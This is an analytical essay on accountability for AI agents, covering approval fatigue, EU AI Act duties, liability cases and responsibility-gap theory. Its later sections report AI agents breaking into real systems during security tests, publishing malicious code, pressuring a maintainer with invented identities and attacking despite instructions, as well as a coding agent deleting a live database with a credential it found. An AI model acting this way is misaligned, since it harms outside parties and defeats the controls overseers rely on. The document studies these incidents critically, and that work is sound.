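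This is a strong case for reviewing only risky or irreversible actions. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* leaves routine approvals to the automated check but returns to manual review when the work affects other teams. The example is a customer story from a vendor, but the distinction is sensible because a mistake would harm colleagues who had no chance to prevent it.

Reducing the number of approval requests won't be enough, because Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Each request must also make the danger clear. An approver at the bank should see who will be able to open the link and which documents it contains, preferably from a source other than the agent. Someone must also classify actions correctly beforehand, because the approver will never see a risky action that the rules label as routine.

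Automating routine checks deals with fatigue, and in Anthropic's experiment the automated check worked equally well throughout long sessions. In an earlier test, it wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. But it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

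In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" work has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite a project's shared history. These are mistakes about permission, which Wang wants the deployer to decide. A bank can reduce them by writing its own rules, and Anthropic lets customers specify which systems to trust and which actions to block. If the bank keeps the standard rules, the developer decides much of what its staff will see.

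Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That may be good advice, but Anthropic's experiment did not test this arrangement, in which a careful expert reviews a few important actions. Someone should test it before banks and hospitals rely on it.

Making actions reversible helps with mistakes that both people and software miss. It also makes the reviewer's job easier, because a fault is often easier to see once it has had an effect. But somebody has to notice the mistake in time, and a leak of a client's file can't be undone. For some actions, a delay could allow time to catch mistakes. A bank could hold outgoing files for an hour, but this helps only if a person or another system checks them during that hour.

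The bank can't use any of these measures to find out how its model fails. To do that, it would have to run its own tests or refuse to buy from suppliers that won't share theirs. Both options require staff and bargaining power.

### Small deployers

IBM's survey included no organisation with fewer than 250 employees, and the average had about 33,500, so its findings may not apply to a dental practice. A practice with an agent that writes to patients has no one to read safety reports or maintain a register of agents. The practice may also have to add its own guardrails, since Staufer and colleagues found that platforms for building business agents tend to leave these to the customer, while consumer agents generally come with them.

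Small customers also have less say over the defaults. In August, Anthropic made its automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, unless the customer had already chosen another setting. It gave administrators at larger enterprises time to review the change first.

A small practice may check its agent's work more thoroughly than a bank does, because a receptionist who knows the patients can read every letter if the agent drafts only ten a day. The practice can also let the agent draft letters but not send them, keep it away from the payment account, and cancel its login if something goes wrong. None of this requires understanding the model. For anything more complicated, the practice depends on whoever chose the default settings, so system builders that sell to small customers should leave irreversible actions switched off until the customer turns them on.

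## What law and regulation assign to each side

A dental practice with no bargaining power still has whatever rights and duties the law gives it. Some rules specify what a supplier must disclose or build into its product, and others make the practice responsible for the letters its agent sends. These rules are easiest to compare by what each party must do before a model or system goes on sale, before it acts, and after it has harmed somebody. The European Union's AI Act mostly covers the first two stages. People seeking compensation for harm still rely mainly on older law, such as negligence and product liability.

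### The AI Act's duties

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Most of its duties for developers and deployers apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, or if it is intended for use in one of eight listed areas, such as education and employment.

| Party | Before release | Before an action | After something goes wrong |
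|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a general-purpose model (Articles 53 and 54) | Document the model, inform system builders of its abilities and limits, and appoint a representative if based outside the EU | No duty | No specific duty |
| Developer of a model with systemic risk (Article 55) | Also test the model, reduce serious risks and protect it against theft | No duty | Report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office |
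| Builder of a high-risk system (mainly Articles 9, 14 and 15) | Manage risks, make the system accurate and robust, and let people oversee and stop it | No duty | Report serious incidents to national authorities |
| Deployer of a high-risk system (Article 26) | No duty | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor it | Suspend use if necessary, and inform the supplier and the authorities |

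The models with "systemic risk" are roughly the most capable ones, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is one. A voluntary code of practice explains how their developers can comply. As Gardhouse and colleagues describe it, the developer must assess at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It must test the model with tools and scaffolds attached, and allow a safety margin for what the tests may have missed. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, it must restrict or withhold the model.

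EU law backs capability gating. The European Commission's AI Office doesn't certify models before they go on sale, so developers still decide whether to release them. But since August 2026 the Commission has been able to tell developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine those that refuse. The EU therefore already has part of the blocking power that Amodei wants for the US government, whose current review of models is voluntary.

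The Act is less demanding about individual actions. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to give this job to people with the necessary training and authority. Wang points out that the deployer may decide how to organise its staff and resources for this. Neither article requires a person to approve each action, except that two people must generally confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, before anyone acts on it.

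The agent that sends the bank's client file to its lawyers might fall outside both articles. The high-risk list includes deciding whether a person may have a loan, but not sending documents to a law firm, however sensitive they are. Under EU data protection law, the bank is still responsible for keeping its clients' personal data secure, and clients can claim compensation from it if a breach harms them.

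### The postponement of the high-risk duties

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties for systems in the listed areas now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

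Model developers' duties began on schedule in August 2025. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) notes that the AI Office's powers to enforce them started a year later, as planned. Until December 2027, the EU will therefore enforce its rules about release but not its rules about overseeing high-risk systems.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and writes that Brussels has only given itself more time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and the delay leaves most of those demands in place. Someone who thinks the Act demands too little of deployers could also call the changes cosmetic, because the delay adds nothing to the deployer duties in Article 26.

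### When a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25, a deployer takes on a system builder's duties, even unintentionally, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose the bank bought its agent to send documents and later lets it decide on personal loans. Once the postponed duties apply, the bank would have to manage the system's risks and document how it works, although it has never examined the model's internals.

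The Omnibus requires the original supplier to help in such a case. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the supplier must provide technical documentation, the system's known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. Deployers currently struggle to get these. But the duty does not apply if the supplier has "clearly specified" that customers should not adapt the system for high-risk uses.

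Excluding high-risk uses also helps a supplier keep its system out of the high-risk category. Under draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its supplier rules out high-risk uses in the instructions, the contract and all other relevant material. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the other material shows that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. Suppliers therefore have good reason to write a thorough exclusion, and a bank that ignores it would have all of a provider's duties and no right to the supplier's help. This is fair when the bank has ignored a plain warning, but if every supplier excluded every high-risk use, banks would have no suitable agent to buy.

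Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a firm that retrains a model counts as the developer of the modified model only if the retraining takes more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ calculations, that threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, far more than a bank would need to teach a model the style of its letters.

The threshold spares ordinary businesses from duties designed for frontier developers. But the computing power used for a modification is a poor measure of its effect on safety. Fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals would use far less computing power than the threshold while making the model much more dangerous.

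### Where the Act fits agents badly

The EU designed most of these rules before agents were widely used. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes systems have clear boundaries and fairly stable risks, but an agent's behaviour depends heavily on its tools and surroundings.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, consistent and robust. Accuracy is easy to measure for a system that recognises images, because each picture has a correct label. An agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to weigh efficiency, fairness and local priorities, so its choices may have no single correct answer to be checked against. This makes consistency hard to measure too, because testers usually measure it as variation in accuracy or robustness over time.

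Robustness fits agents better because it concerns how steadily a system behaves as conditions change. But here the Act mostly addresses technical faults and suggests remedies such as backup systems. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how pricing algorithms at German petrol stations learned to collude, raising margins at drivers' expense. Nothing had broken down, so a backup would not have protected the drivers.

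Article 9 requires the system builder to keep reviewing risks throughout the system's life, which suits agents. But it covers only risks the builder can reasonably reduce through design or by giving customers technical information, so it may miss harms that arise from how an agent interacts with a particular bank's data and other software.

The bank controls those conditions, but the Act requires little of it. Gardhouse and colleagues call this "concerning" and count logging and monitoring as the deployer's only duties that bear on performance. This slightly understates the deployer's role, since the competent overseers that Article 26 requires should also catch some errors. But Article 26 does not require the bank to limit an agent's permissions to what its task needs, which would probably prevent more harm than additional logging.

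The rules on sharing information are also vague. Article 53 requires a developer to give system builders a "good understanding" of a model's abilities and limits. A developer could write that its model does well on most tasks and add a few general caveats, and Gardhouse and colleagues find few procedures a system builder could use to demand more. Article 53 gives the bank no right to this information, because developers owe it only to firms that build the model into their own systems.

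Gardhouse and colleagues are more positive about the code of practice for the most capable models. They consider its combination of testing, scenarios and outside review fairly comprehensive. But its safeguards work best against single harmful requests and are weaker when an agent causes harm through a long series of individually acceptable steps. The mandatory outside evaluations are also periodic, so they may miss misuse that develops between them.

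Enforcement is also difficult because the Act splits it between the AI Office and national authorities. If a bank's agent failed because of both a weakness in the model and a bad choice of permissions, each authority might have only part of the case. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that this could slow intervention, which matters more for an agent that keeps acting while officials decide who is in charge.

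### Singapore, the United Kingdom and New Zealand

Singapore's framework for agents, from IMDA, is voluntary, but it is more useful than the AI Act to a bank choosing which actions need approval. Under the framework, as Wang summarises it, people must remain accountable, humans must keep meaningful control throughout an agent's life, and each organisation must allocate responsibilities among its own staff and with outside suppliers.

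The UK relies on existing law. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from the Competition and Markets Authority, makes a business responsible for an agent "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does", even if another company designed or supplies the agent. The business should test the agent before using it, have people check its decisions, and fix problems quickly. A business that breaks consumer law could face a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and have to compensate customers.

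New Zealand's Commerce Commission took the same position in November 2026. News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026) reports that a firm can be liable if its chatbot promises refunds the firm doesn't offer, even if it bought the tool from an outside supplier. The Commission was explaining how two existing Acts apply, not creating new law. Neither regulator makes liability depend on whether the deployer understood the model. A dental practice would therefore be responsible to its patients for an agent's misleading statements, even if it had no way to discover the agent's faults.

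Personal agents, which people use to shop or manage their own affairs, complicate this picture because the person giving the instructions is a consumer. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together four UK regulators: the CMA, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Information Commission and the communications regulator Ofcom. Their joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), published on 30 October, describes how existing law applies to personal agents and how the four will work together. In April the forum had warned that agents were outpacing existing oversight and blurring liability, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026).

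The regulators followed the statement with a letter to ministers on 16 November. In it, they complained that firms' engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*). Eight days later, Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the UK. The CMA (2026) disclosed that Meta had made its terms fairer to consumers after several weeks of talks.

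The CMA puts most of the duties for such products on the supplier, which will always know far more than its customers about how the agent works. Consumers decide how much the agent may do, but the supplier must explain the risks, make the agent easy to control, and avoid surprising terms about who is responsible if something goes wrong. The CMA advises consumers to check their settings and perhaps give the agent little autonomy at first.

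The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as for financial firms. This is a modest step towards addressing developers directly, since a bank's regulator would normally deal with the bank and leave it to manage its suppliers.

### Does regulation favour the deployer?

Wang compares public frameworks from five places and finds stronger support for distributing operational accountability than for giving frontier providers unilateral control. The table adds each framework's legal status.

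| Framework | Legal status | Wang's reading |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding, with fines | Mixed, leaning towards developers |
| US risk management framework from NIST, the federal standards institute | Voluntary | Strongly towards deployers |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Voluntary | Strongly towards deployers |
| Japan's business guidelines and AI law | Voluntary guidelines, and a law without penalties | Towards deployers |
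| Canada's code for generative AI | Voluntary | Between the two |

The narrow version of the claim is correct. None of the five gives a developer the final say over a customer's ordinary actions. The guidance from the UK and New Zealand, which Wang did not consider, supports the related point that a business is responsible for what its agent does to its customers.

Wang's broader claim, that public governance is moving towards deployers, has much weaker support. Four of the five frameworks are voluntary or carry no penalties, and several are handbooks for organisations that use AI, so they naturally focus on what those organisations should do. The only framework in the table with fines is also the only one that leans towards developers.

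Recent legal changes don't clearly shift responsibility towards deployers either. The EU has postponed the duties of deployers of high-risk systems but kept those of model developers on schedule. In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose duties on developers. Wang also leaves out consumer law on personal agents, where UK regulators expect a great deal of the supplier.

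The UK's guidance holds a business responsible for its agent, but it doesn't forbid the business from letting a supplier decide, and it gives the business no way to make the supplier's software follow its instructions. Wang's rule is compatible with all of these frameworks, but none of them requires it.

### Who pays after harm

A customer harmed by an AI agent will usually sue the business that used it. In a negligence claim, the customer must show that the business owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused a loss.

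The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that a passenger could claim the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, but the airline did not allow claims after travel. The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

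The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The airline also pointed out that the chatbot had linked to the correct policy on its website, but the tribunal said customers need not check one part of a website against another. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the tribunal did not consider whether the chatbot's supplier should bear some of the loss, because the supplier was not a party.

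Agency law generally makes a person who authorises someone else to act on their behalf responsible for that act. Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI* notes that it is unclear whether software can be an "agent" in this sense, because it has no legal personality. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, which expects courts to avoid this difficulty by asking whether whoever deployed the software authorised its conduct.

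The same body of law can also apply to the supplier. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleged that screening software from the HR company Workday had rejected his applications to more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. Workday replied that the employers made the decisions. In July 2024 the court let the discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. The employers had allegedly delegated the task of rejecting candidates to Workday, rather than just using its software to apply their own criteria.

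The court decided only whether the claims could go ahead, not whether Workday had discriminated. But by its reasoning, a system builder whose product makes a decision the customer used to make may be liable for that decision alongside the customer. Similarly, if a bank let its supplier's standard rules determine which files could be sent outside the bank, the supplier might share liability.

A deployer's permission also doesn't always make an action lawful. PYMNTS reports that Perplexity's shopping agent logged into people's Amazon accounts at their request. In March 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked the agent because Amazon had not authorised its access and the users' permission was not enough. Perplexity appealed to the Ninth Circuit. If the ruling stands, website owners would have a legal veto over agents acting on their sites, much like the one the large US banks adopted for payments.

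### Product liability

Product liability makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective goods. It can be easier to prove than negligence, because in many cases the injured person doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. Courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product, but the EU's revised Product Liability Directive defines it as one. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date.

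The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. A developer whose model is a defective component of someone else's product can be liable along with the product's manufacturer. A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes liable as a manufacturer. A court can presume a defect if one is at least likely and the technical complexity of the case would make it excessively hard for the claimant to prove. This should help people who can't inspect a model.

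The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property, and the loss of data that people don't use for their work. Only individuals can claim, so a company can't use it to recover lost revenue. A breach of privacy is not enough on its own. If the bank's agent sent a client's file to strangers, the client would probably have to claim under data protection law instead. A hospital patient physically harmed by a defective agent would have a much better claim under the directive.

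The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made negligence claims over AI easier to prove. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, so claimants must rely on each country's ordinary negligence rules for harms that product liability doesn't cover.

American courts have begun to consider whether a model's developer can be liable as the maker of a component. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over a chatbot app after her son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her pursue product liability claims about the app's design. The judge also let her claim against Google go ahead, on the theory that Google had helped build its model into the app. The ruling was only on the pleadings, but it suggests that a developer's liability may depend on how closely it worked with the system builder. That could discourage developers from giving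 help that makes a product safer.

Florida's attorney general has since sued OpenAI on a similar theory of defective design and inadequate warnings, according to PYMNTS. Frankfurt Kurnit warns that conduct that looks reasonable today may look negligent once the industry settles on standards. Developers that publish careful tests may therefore raise the standard for those that don't.

### State law and contracts

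Under California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. This would rule out Air Canada's suggestion about its chatbot. But defendants can still dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or blame another party. In the bank's case, the bank and its suppliers could still blame one another.

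The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue developers under federal law for defective design or failure to warn. A deployer that substantially modified or intentionally misused the system would take on a developer's liability. The bill would also restrict contract terms that limit a developer's liability. Like the EU's approach, it would tie liability to whoever shaped the product.

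Until such a law passes, contracts determine much of what companies owe each other. Suppose the bank has to pay clients £2 million after a leak that was entirely the system builder's fault. If the contract caps the system builder's liability at one year's fees, or £100,000, the bank has to cover the other £1.9 million. A large bank might negotiate a higher cap, but the dental practice would have to accept the standard terms.

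Contracts can't take away the rights of people who never agreed to them. Frankfurt Kurnit writes that allocations between businesses "do not bind consumers or regulators", and that courts may look closely at a disclaimer by a party that designed or controlled the agent. The bank's clients can therefore recover from the bank in full. The cap determines only who ultimately bears the cost, which will often be the deployer even when the developer or system builder could have prevented the harm more cheaply.

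### The gap for model developers

Rossini (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that essential gaps remain in the law on liability for AI agents, especially for model developers. The rules above largely support this. The AI Act lets officials fine a developer but gives victims no right to compensation. The EU's product liability rules exclude most losses that businesses suffer. An American court may eventually hold a developer liable as the maker of a component, but in *Workday* and *Garcia* the courts decided only that the claims could proceed.

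The gap is widest for the extreme harms that justify control at release. Suppose a criminal group uses a model to attack a hospital. The group won't pay damages, and the hospital has no contract with the developer. If the hospital sues the developer for negligence, the developer can argue that the criminals' deliberate act was the real cause. The hospital would then need to prove that the attack was foreseeable and that reasonable safeguards would have stopped it, when the developer holds most of the evidence.

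This is a problem for Wang's division of authority, because developers may bear very few of the consequences when a release goes badly. Under Wang's own standard of consequence alignment, developers should have that authority only if they face stronger liability or a public body can overrule them. The EU has given a public body that power over the most capable models, while the United States has so far mostly left the matter to state disclosure laws and the courts.

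Liability alone might not be enough, because the damage from a pandemic could exceed the value of any company. A developer can't pay more than it owns, so it has no financial reason to worry about damage beyond that amount. Fines have the same limit, so for the worst harms, the power to block a release matters more than punishing the developer afterwards.

### Dogs, foxes and wolves

*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center to sort AI systems as medieval English law sorted animals. A system's category would depend on how risky it is and whether somebody can be held accountable for it.

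| | Someone is accountable | Nobody is clearly accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Pomeranian: a city's chatbot for small businesses | Fox: an open-source model that thousands of people copy and alter |
| High risk | Pit bull: a system that prioritises emergency patients | Wolf: a network of agents that earns money and creates more agents |

The scheme compares AI systems to four kinds of animal. Owners of "Pomeranians" fix mistakes and compensate people. "Pit bulls" need closer regulation, but their owners can also be liable. The law would mostly tolerate "foxes", unless a creator deliberately shared a malicious model or was extremely careless. Medieval authorities killed wolves, and in this scheme "wolves" are the AI systems that existing law would struggle most to handle.

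The scheme is right to focus on whether an owner exists, since a liability rule is useless without a defendant. By this test, the same open-weight model may need different treatment depending on who runs it, a difference that sorting models once, at release, would miss. A copy run by a hospital has an accountable owner, while a copy run by anonymous criminals may have none that anyone can find.

Farrar offers the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a security test and hacked into Hugging Face as one version of the wolf scenario. But the agents were known to be OpenAI's, so they were closer to pit bulls that had got off the lead, and OpenAI was the obvious defendant. A system can be out of control and still have an owner, and the law should not release a developer from responsibility because it lost control.

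The comparison with dogs also leaves out the division between developer and deployer. A dog normally has one owner, who both trains and controls it. With the bank's agent, the developer did most of the training, the system builder made the controls, and the bank decided how to use it. The Harvard scheme could establish that the agent should be classed with dogs, but a court would still have to decide how much each of the three should pay.

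## Where responsibility is lost between developer and deployer

Before a court can divide a loss among a developer, a system builder and a bank, someone has to work out what each should have done differently. This is often hard with AI agents, and writers tend to call every such case a "responsibility gap". The term covers at least four situations, which need different remedies. Here they are for the bank whose agent sends a client's file to the wrong people.

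| Situation | How it could arise at the bank |
|---|---|
| Nobody knew | No one had discovered that the model confuses law firms with similar names |
| Nobody had the power to stop it | The manager spotted the mistake, but a stranger had already downloaded the file |
| Each relied on the other | The developer assumed that the bank would check every recipient, and the bank assumed that the developer had tested for such mistakes |
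| Blame fell on someone without control | The bank disciplined the manager, although the approval screen had not shown who could open the link |

### Matthias, Thompson and Elish

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People normally hold the maker or operator of a machine responsible because that person could know what the machine would do and could make it do something else. Matthias argued that when a machine learns as it works, its maker can't predict it and its operator can't control it, so blaming either would be unfair. He concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they do.

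Most of today's agents don't learn while they work, so a developer can study the finished model before selling it. This makes "we couldn't have predicted it" a weaker excuse than it was for the makers of Matthias's learning machines.

Ignorance doesn't always excuse people. Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) separates someone's failure to find something out from the harm they later cause unknowingly. A doctor who gives an outdated treatment may sincerely believe in it and still deserve blame for not keeping up with the research. If nobody knew that an agent confuses law firms, the next question is who should have tested it.

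Dennis Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) describes a "problem of many hands" in government that also fits supply chains well. So many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson rejects blaming whoever is at the top regardless of what that person did. He also rejects blaming the organisation as a whole, which usually means that no one in particular has to answer. He would instead hold an official responsible if the official's act or omission contributed to the result and neither ignorance nor compulsion excuses it. Several people can meet this test at once, so a developer that should have tested for a fault can't escape blame by pointing out that the bank that deployed the system should have caught it too.

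In an AI supply chain, responsibility is divided among many people at separate companies, and unlike in a ministry, no common superior can order all the companies to open their records.

Madeleine Clare Elish describes the opposite failure in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A "moral crumple zone" is a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it, and so protects the reputation of the system and its makers. Elish's examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France Flight 447.

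In 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone, so the driver was partly to blame. But Uber had created a job watching a machine that rarely needed help, and people are bad at such jobs. A bank that asks one manager to approve hundreds of an AI agent's actions creates a similar job.

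### Philosophers who deny that there is a gap

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argue in *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023) that responsibility gaps don't exist. Some harms are accidents for which nobody deserves blame. For the rest, blame belongs indirectly to the designers, manufacturers or regulators who allowed a machine to pose too great a risk. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp think the real danger is a "control gap", where a machine is riskier than it should be.

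Daniel Tigard reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). Holding someone responsible can mean demanding an explanation, criticising their character or imposing a penalty, and Tigard thinks these practices are flexible enough to adapt to new technology.

Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, accept part of this. They think the word "autonomous" has misled people, because engineers use it for a system that runs without step-by-step instructions, while moral philosophers use it for a being that can govern itself by principles. When a company explains a failure by calling its system autonomous, it draws attention away from the people who trained the system, set its permissions and chose to use it. But Medsker and Virmani still see an accountability vacuum, because several parties each control only part of what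 happens, agents act faster than people can intervene, and the law assumes human decisions made one after another.

The deniers are probably right about blame in principle. But a client whose file has leaked has to find who was at fault, prove it and win compensation, and the companies involved hold most of the evidence. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies, reports that organisations using language models "routinely lack a named accountable actor", a record of how an output was produced and a set process for correction. The review doesn't measure how often this happens. If it is roughly right, though, a victim may be unable to hold anyone responsible even when somebody deserves the blame.

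### The Claude test incidents

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, the earliest in April, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. In August the company found a fourth, from January.

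Each model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a practice network in a hacking exercise. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfigured setting in the environment of Irregular, an outside testing firm, left the connection open. In the incident that worries Anthropic most, Mythos 5 published malicious code in a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it.

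Neither company knew about the open connection, apparently because each relied on the other to have checked. Anthropic blames a "misunderstanding" between the two and lists precautions that either could have taken, such as testing every route to the internet beforehand and reading the logs more carefully. Irregular could also have avoided giving a fictional target the same name as a real company, and Anthropic could have told the models which systems were off limits.

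Anthropic had spent much of the spring improving its own security, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all", and that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

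The open connection explains how the models reached real companies but not why they attacked them. In July Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything they met was part of the exercise. In September it withdrew much of that defence in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same outputs without the preceding context, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. The researchers also replayed the incident with stronger hints that the internet was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence became unambiguous.

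Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to its models' biased reasoning about evidence and recklessness in pursuing a task. Anthropic is responsible for those faults, since Irregular had no part in training the models. The faults don't remove the responsibility for the setting, because the models could not have reached anyone if either company had closed the connection. The models would also have done little harm in that setting if they had stopped at the first clear signs of a real target.

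Anthropic wrote that many factors had contributed but that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This promise covers repairs but leaves open how to divide the blame and who should compensate the victims. It is still useful, because two companies that each plan to fix half of a problem can easily leave part of it unfixed.

The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the break-ins. If Anthropic had not looked for them, or had kept quiet about what it found, these victims could not have held anyone responsible, because they would not have known about the harm.

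### The UK AI Security Institute's July test

The UK AI Security Institute can't claim it was unaware of its own settings. Its *Incident Report* explains that it deliberately left internet access on so that agents could download tools and do what a skilled human attacker could do. It also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, which developers allow trusted testers to do. Both choices were common practice among testers.

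AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

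AISI had the power to stop the agents, and it shut down every run within about an hour of the alert. But the unauthorised activity had started three days earlier. AISI had no system designed to watch the test as it ran, so the alert came from general security monitoring, which detected odd traffic. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American (*AI agents went rogue again*) that the year's incidents had different causes but one failure in common: "they weren't being monitored".

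AISI had also not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because such instructions had not clearly been necessary for models with alignment training. It relied on Anthropic's training to keep the model within bounds. Anthropic, in turn, relied on AISI to contain the model, which it had supplied for testing without its usual filters. Anthropic itself says this is safe only if the tester contains the model properly.

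AISI could have prevented the incident, whatever the model's tendencies, with the tighter network controls it already used in all its other evaluations. It admits that it accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a mistake in the task also made success appear impossible to the agent unless it went out of bounds.

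A better briefing from AISI would have helped less than one might expect. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated the incident for AISI from the point where the model was about to submit the malicious code. They added up to 16 statements or hints to the model's working notes that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person. It still continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions.

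The researchers then added a section to the notes telling the model not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. An instruction in the original prompt might have worked better than one in the notes, and a model may behave differently if it suspects a simulation. But the result suggests that AISI could have greatly reduced the risk, though not eliminated it, by writing a clear rule. Five of the six other models tested also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause harm, so the fault isn't Anthropic's alone.

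AISI disclosed the incident within a week and described its own choices as part of the cause. Anthropic's first response, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), was vaguer, saying that the incident "underscores the need for a broader conversation" about testing capable agents safely. By October Anthropic had published its own study of what the model had done wrong. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), published the same day, said that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. Each side had examined the layer it controlled, which may have been easier because AISI had found no harm that required compensation.

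The maintainer came closest to being a moral crumple zone. They hadn't agreed to any test, didn't know that an AI agent was behind the messages, and were the last obstacle to the malicious code. If they had given in and approved the change, the project's users would probably have blamed them.

### A deleted database

Both of those cases happened during safety tests. PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its live database during ordinary work in April 2026. Its coding agent, made by Cursor and running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database and the attached backups with a single request to Railway, which hosted them. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the outage lasted 30 hours. Railway later recovered the data.

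The deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to supervise it, so the chances to prevent it all came earlier and were spread over four companies. PocketOS decided what the agent could reach, and Cursor controlled the agent's approval steps. Anthropic had trained a model that would use a credential it happened to find on the user's computer. Railway's system carried out the request immediately.

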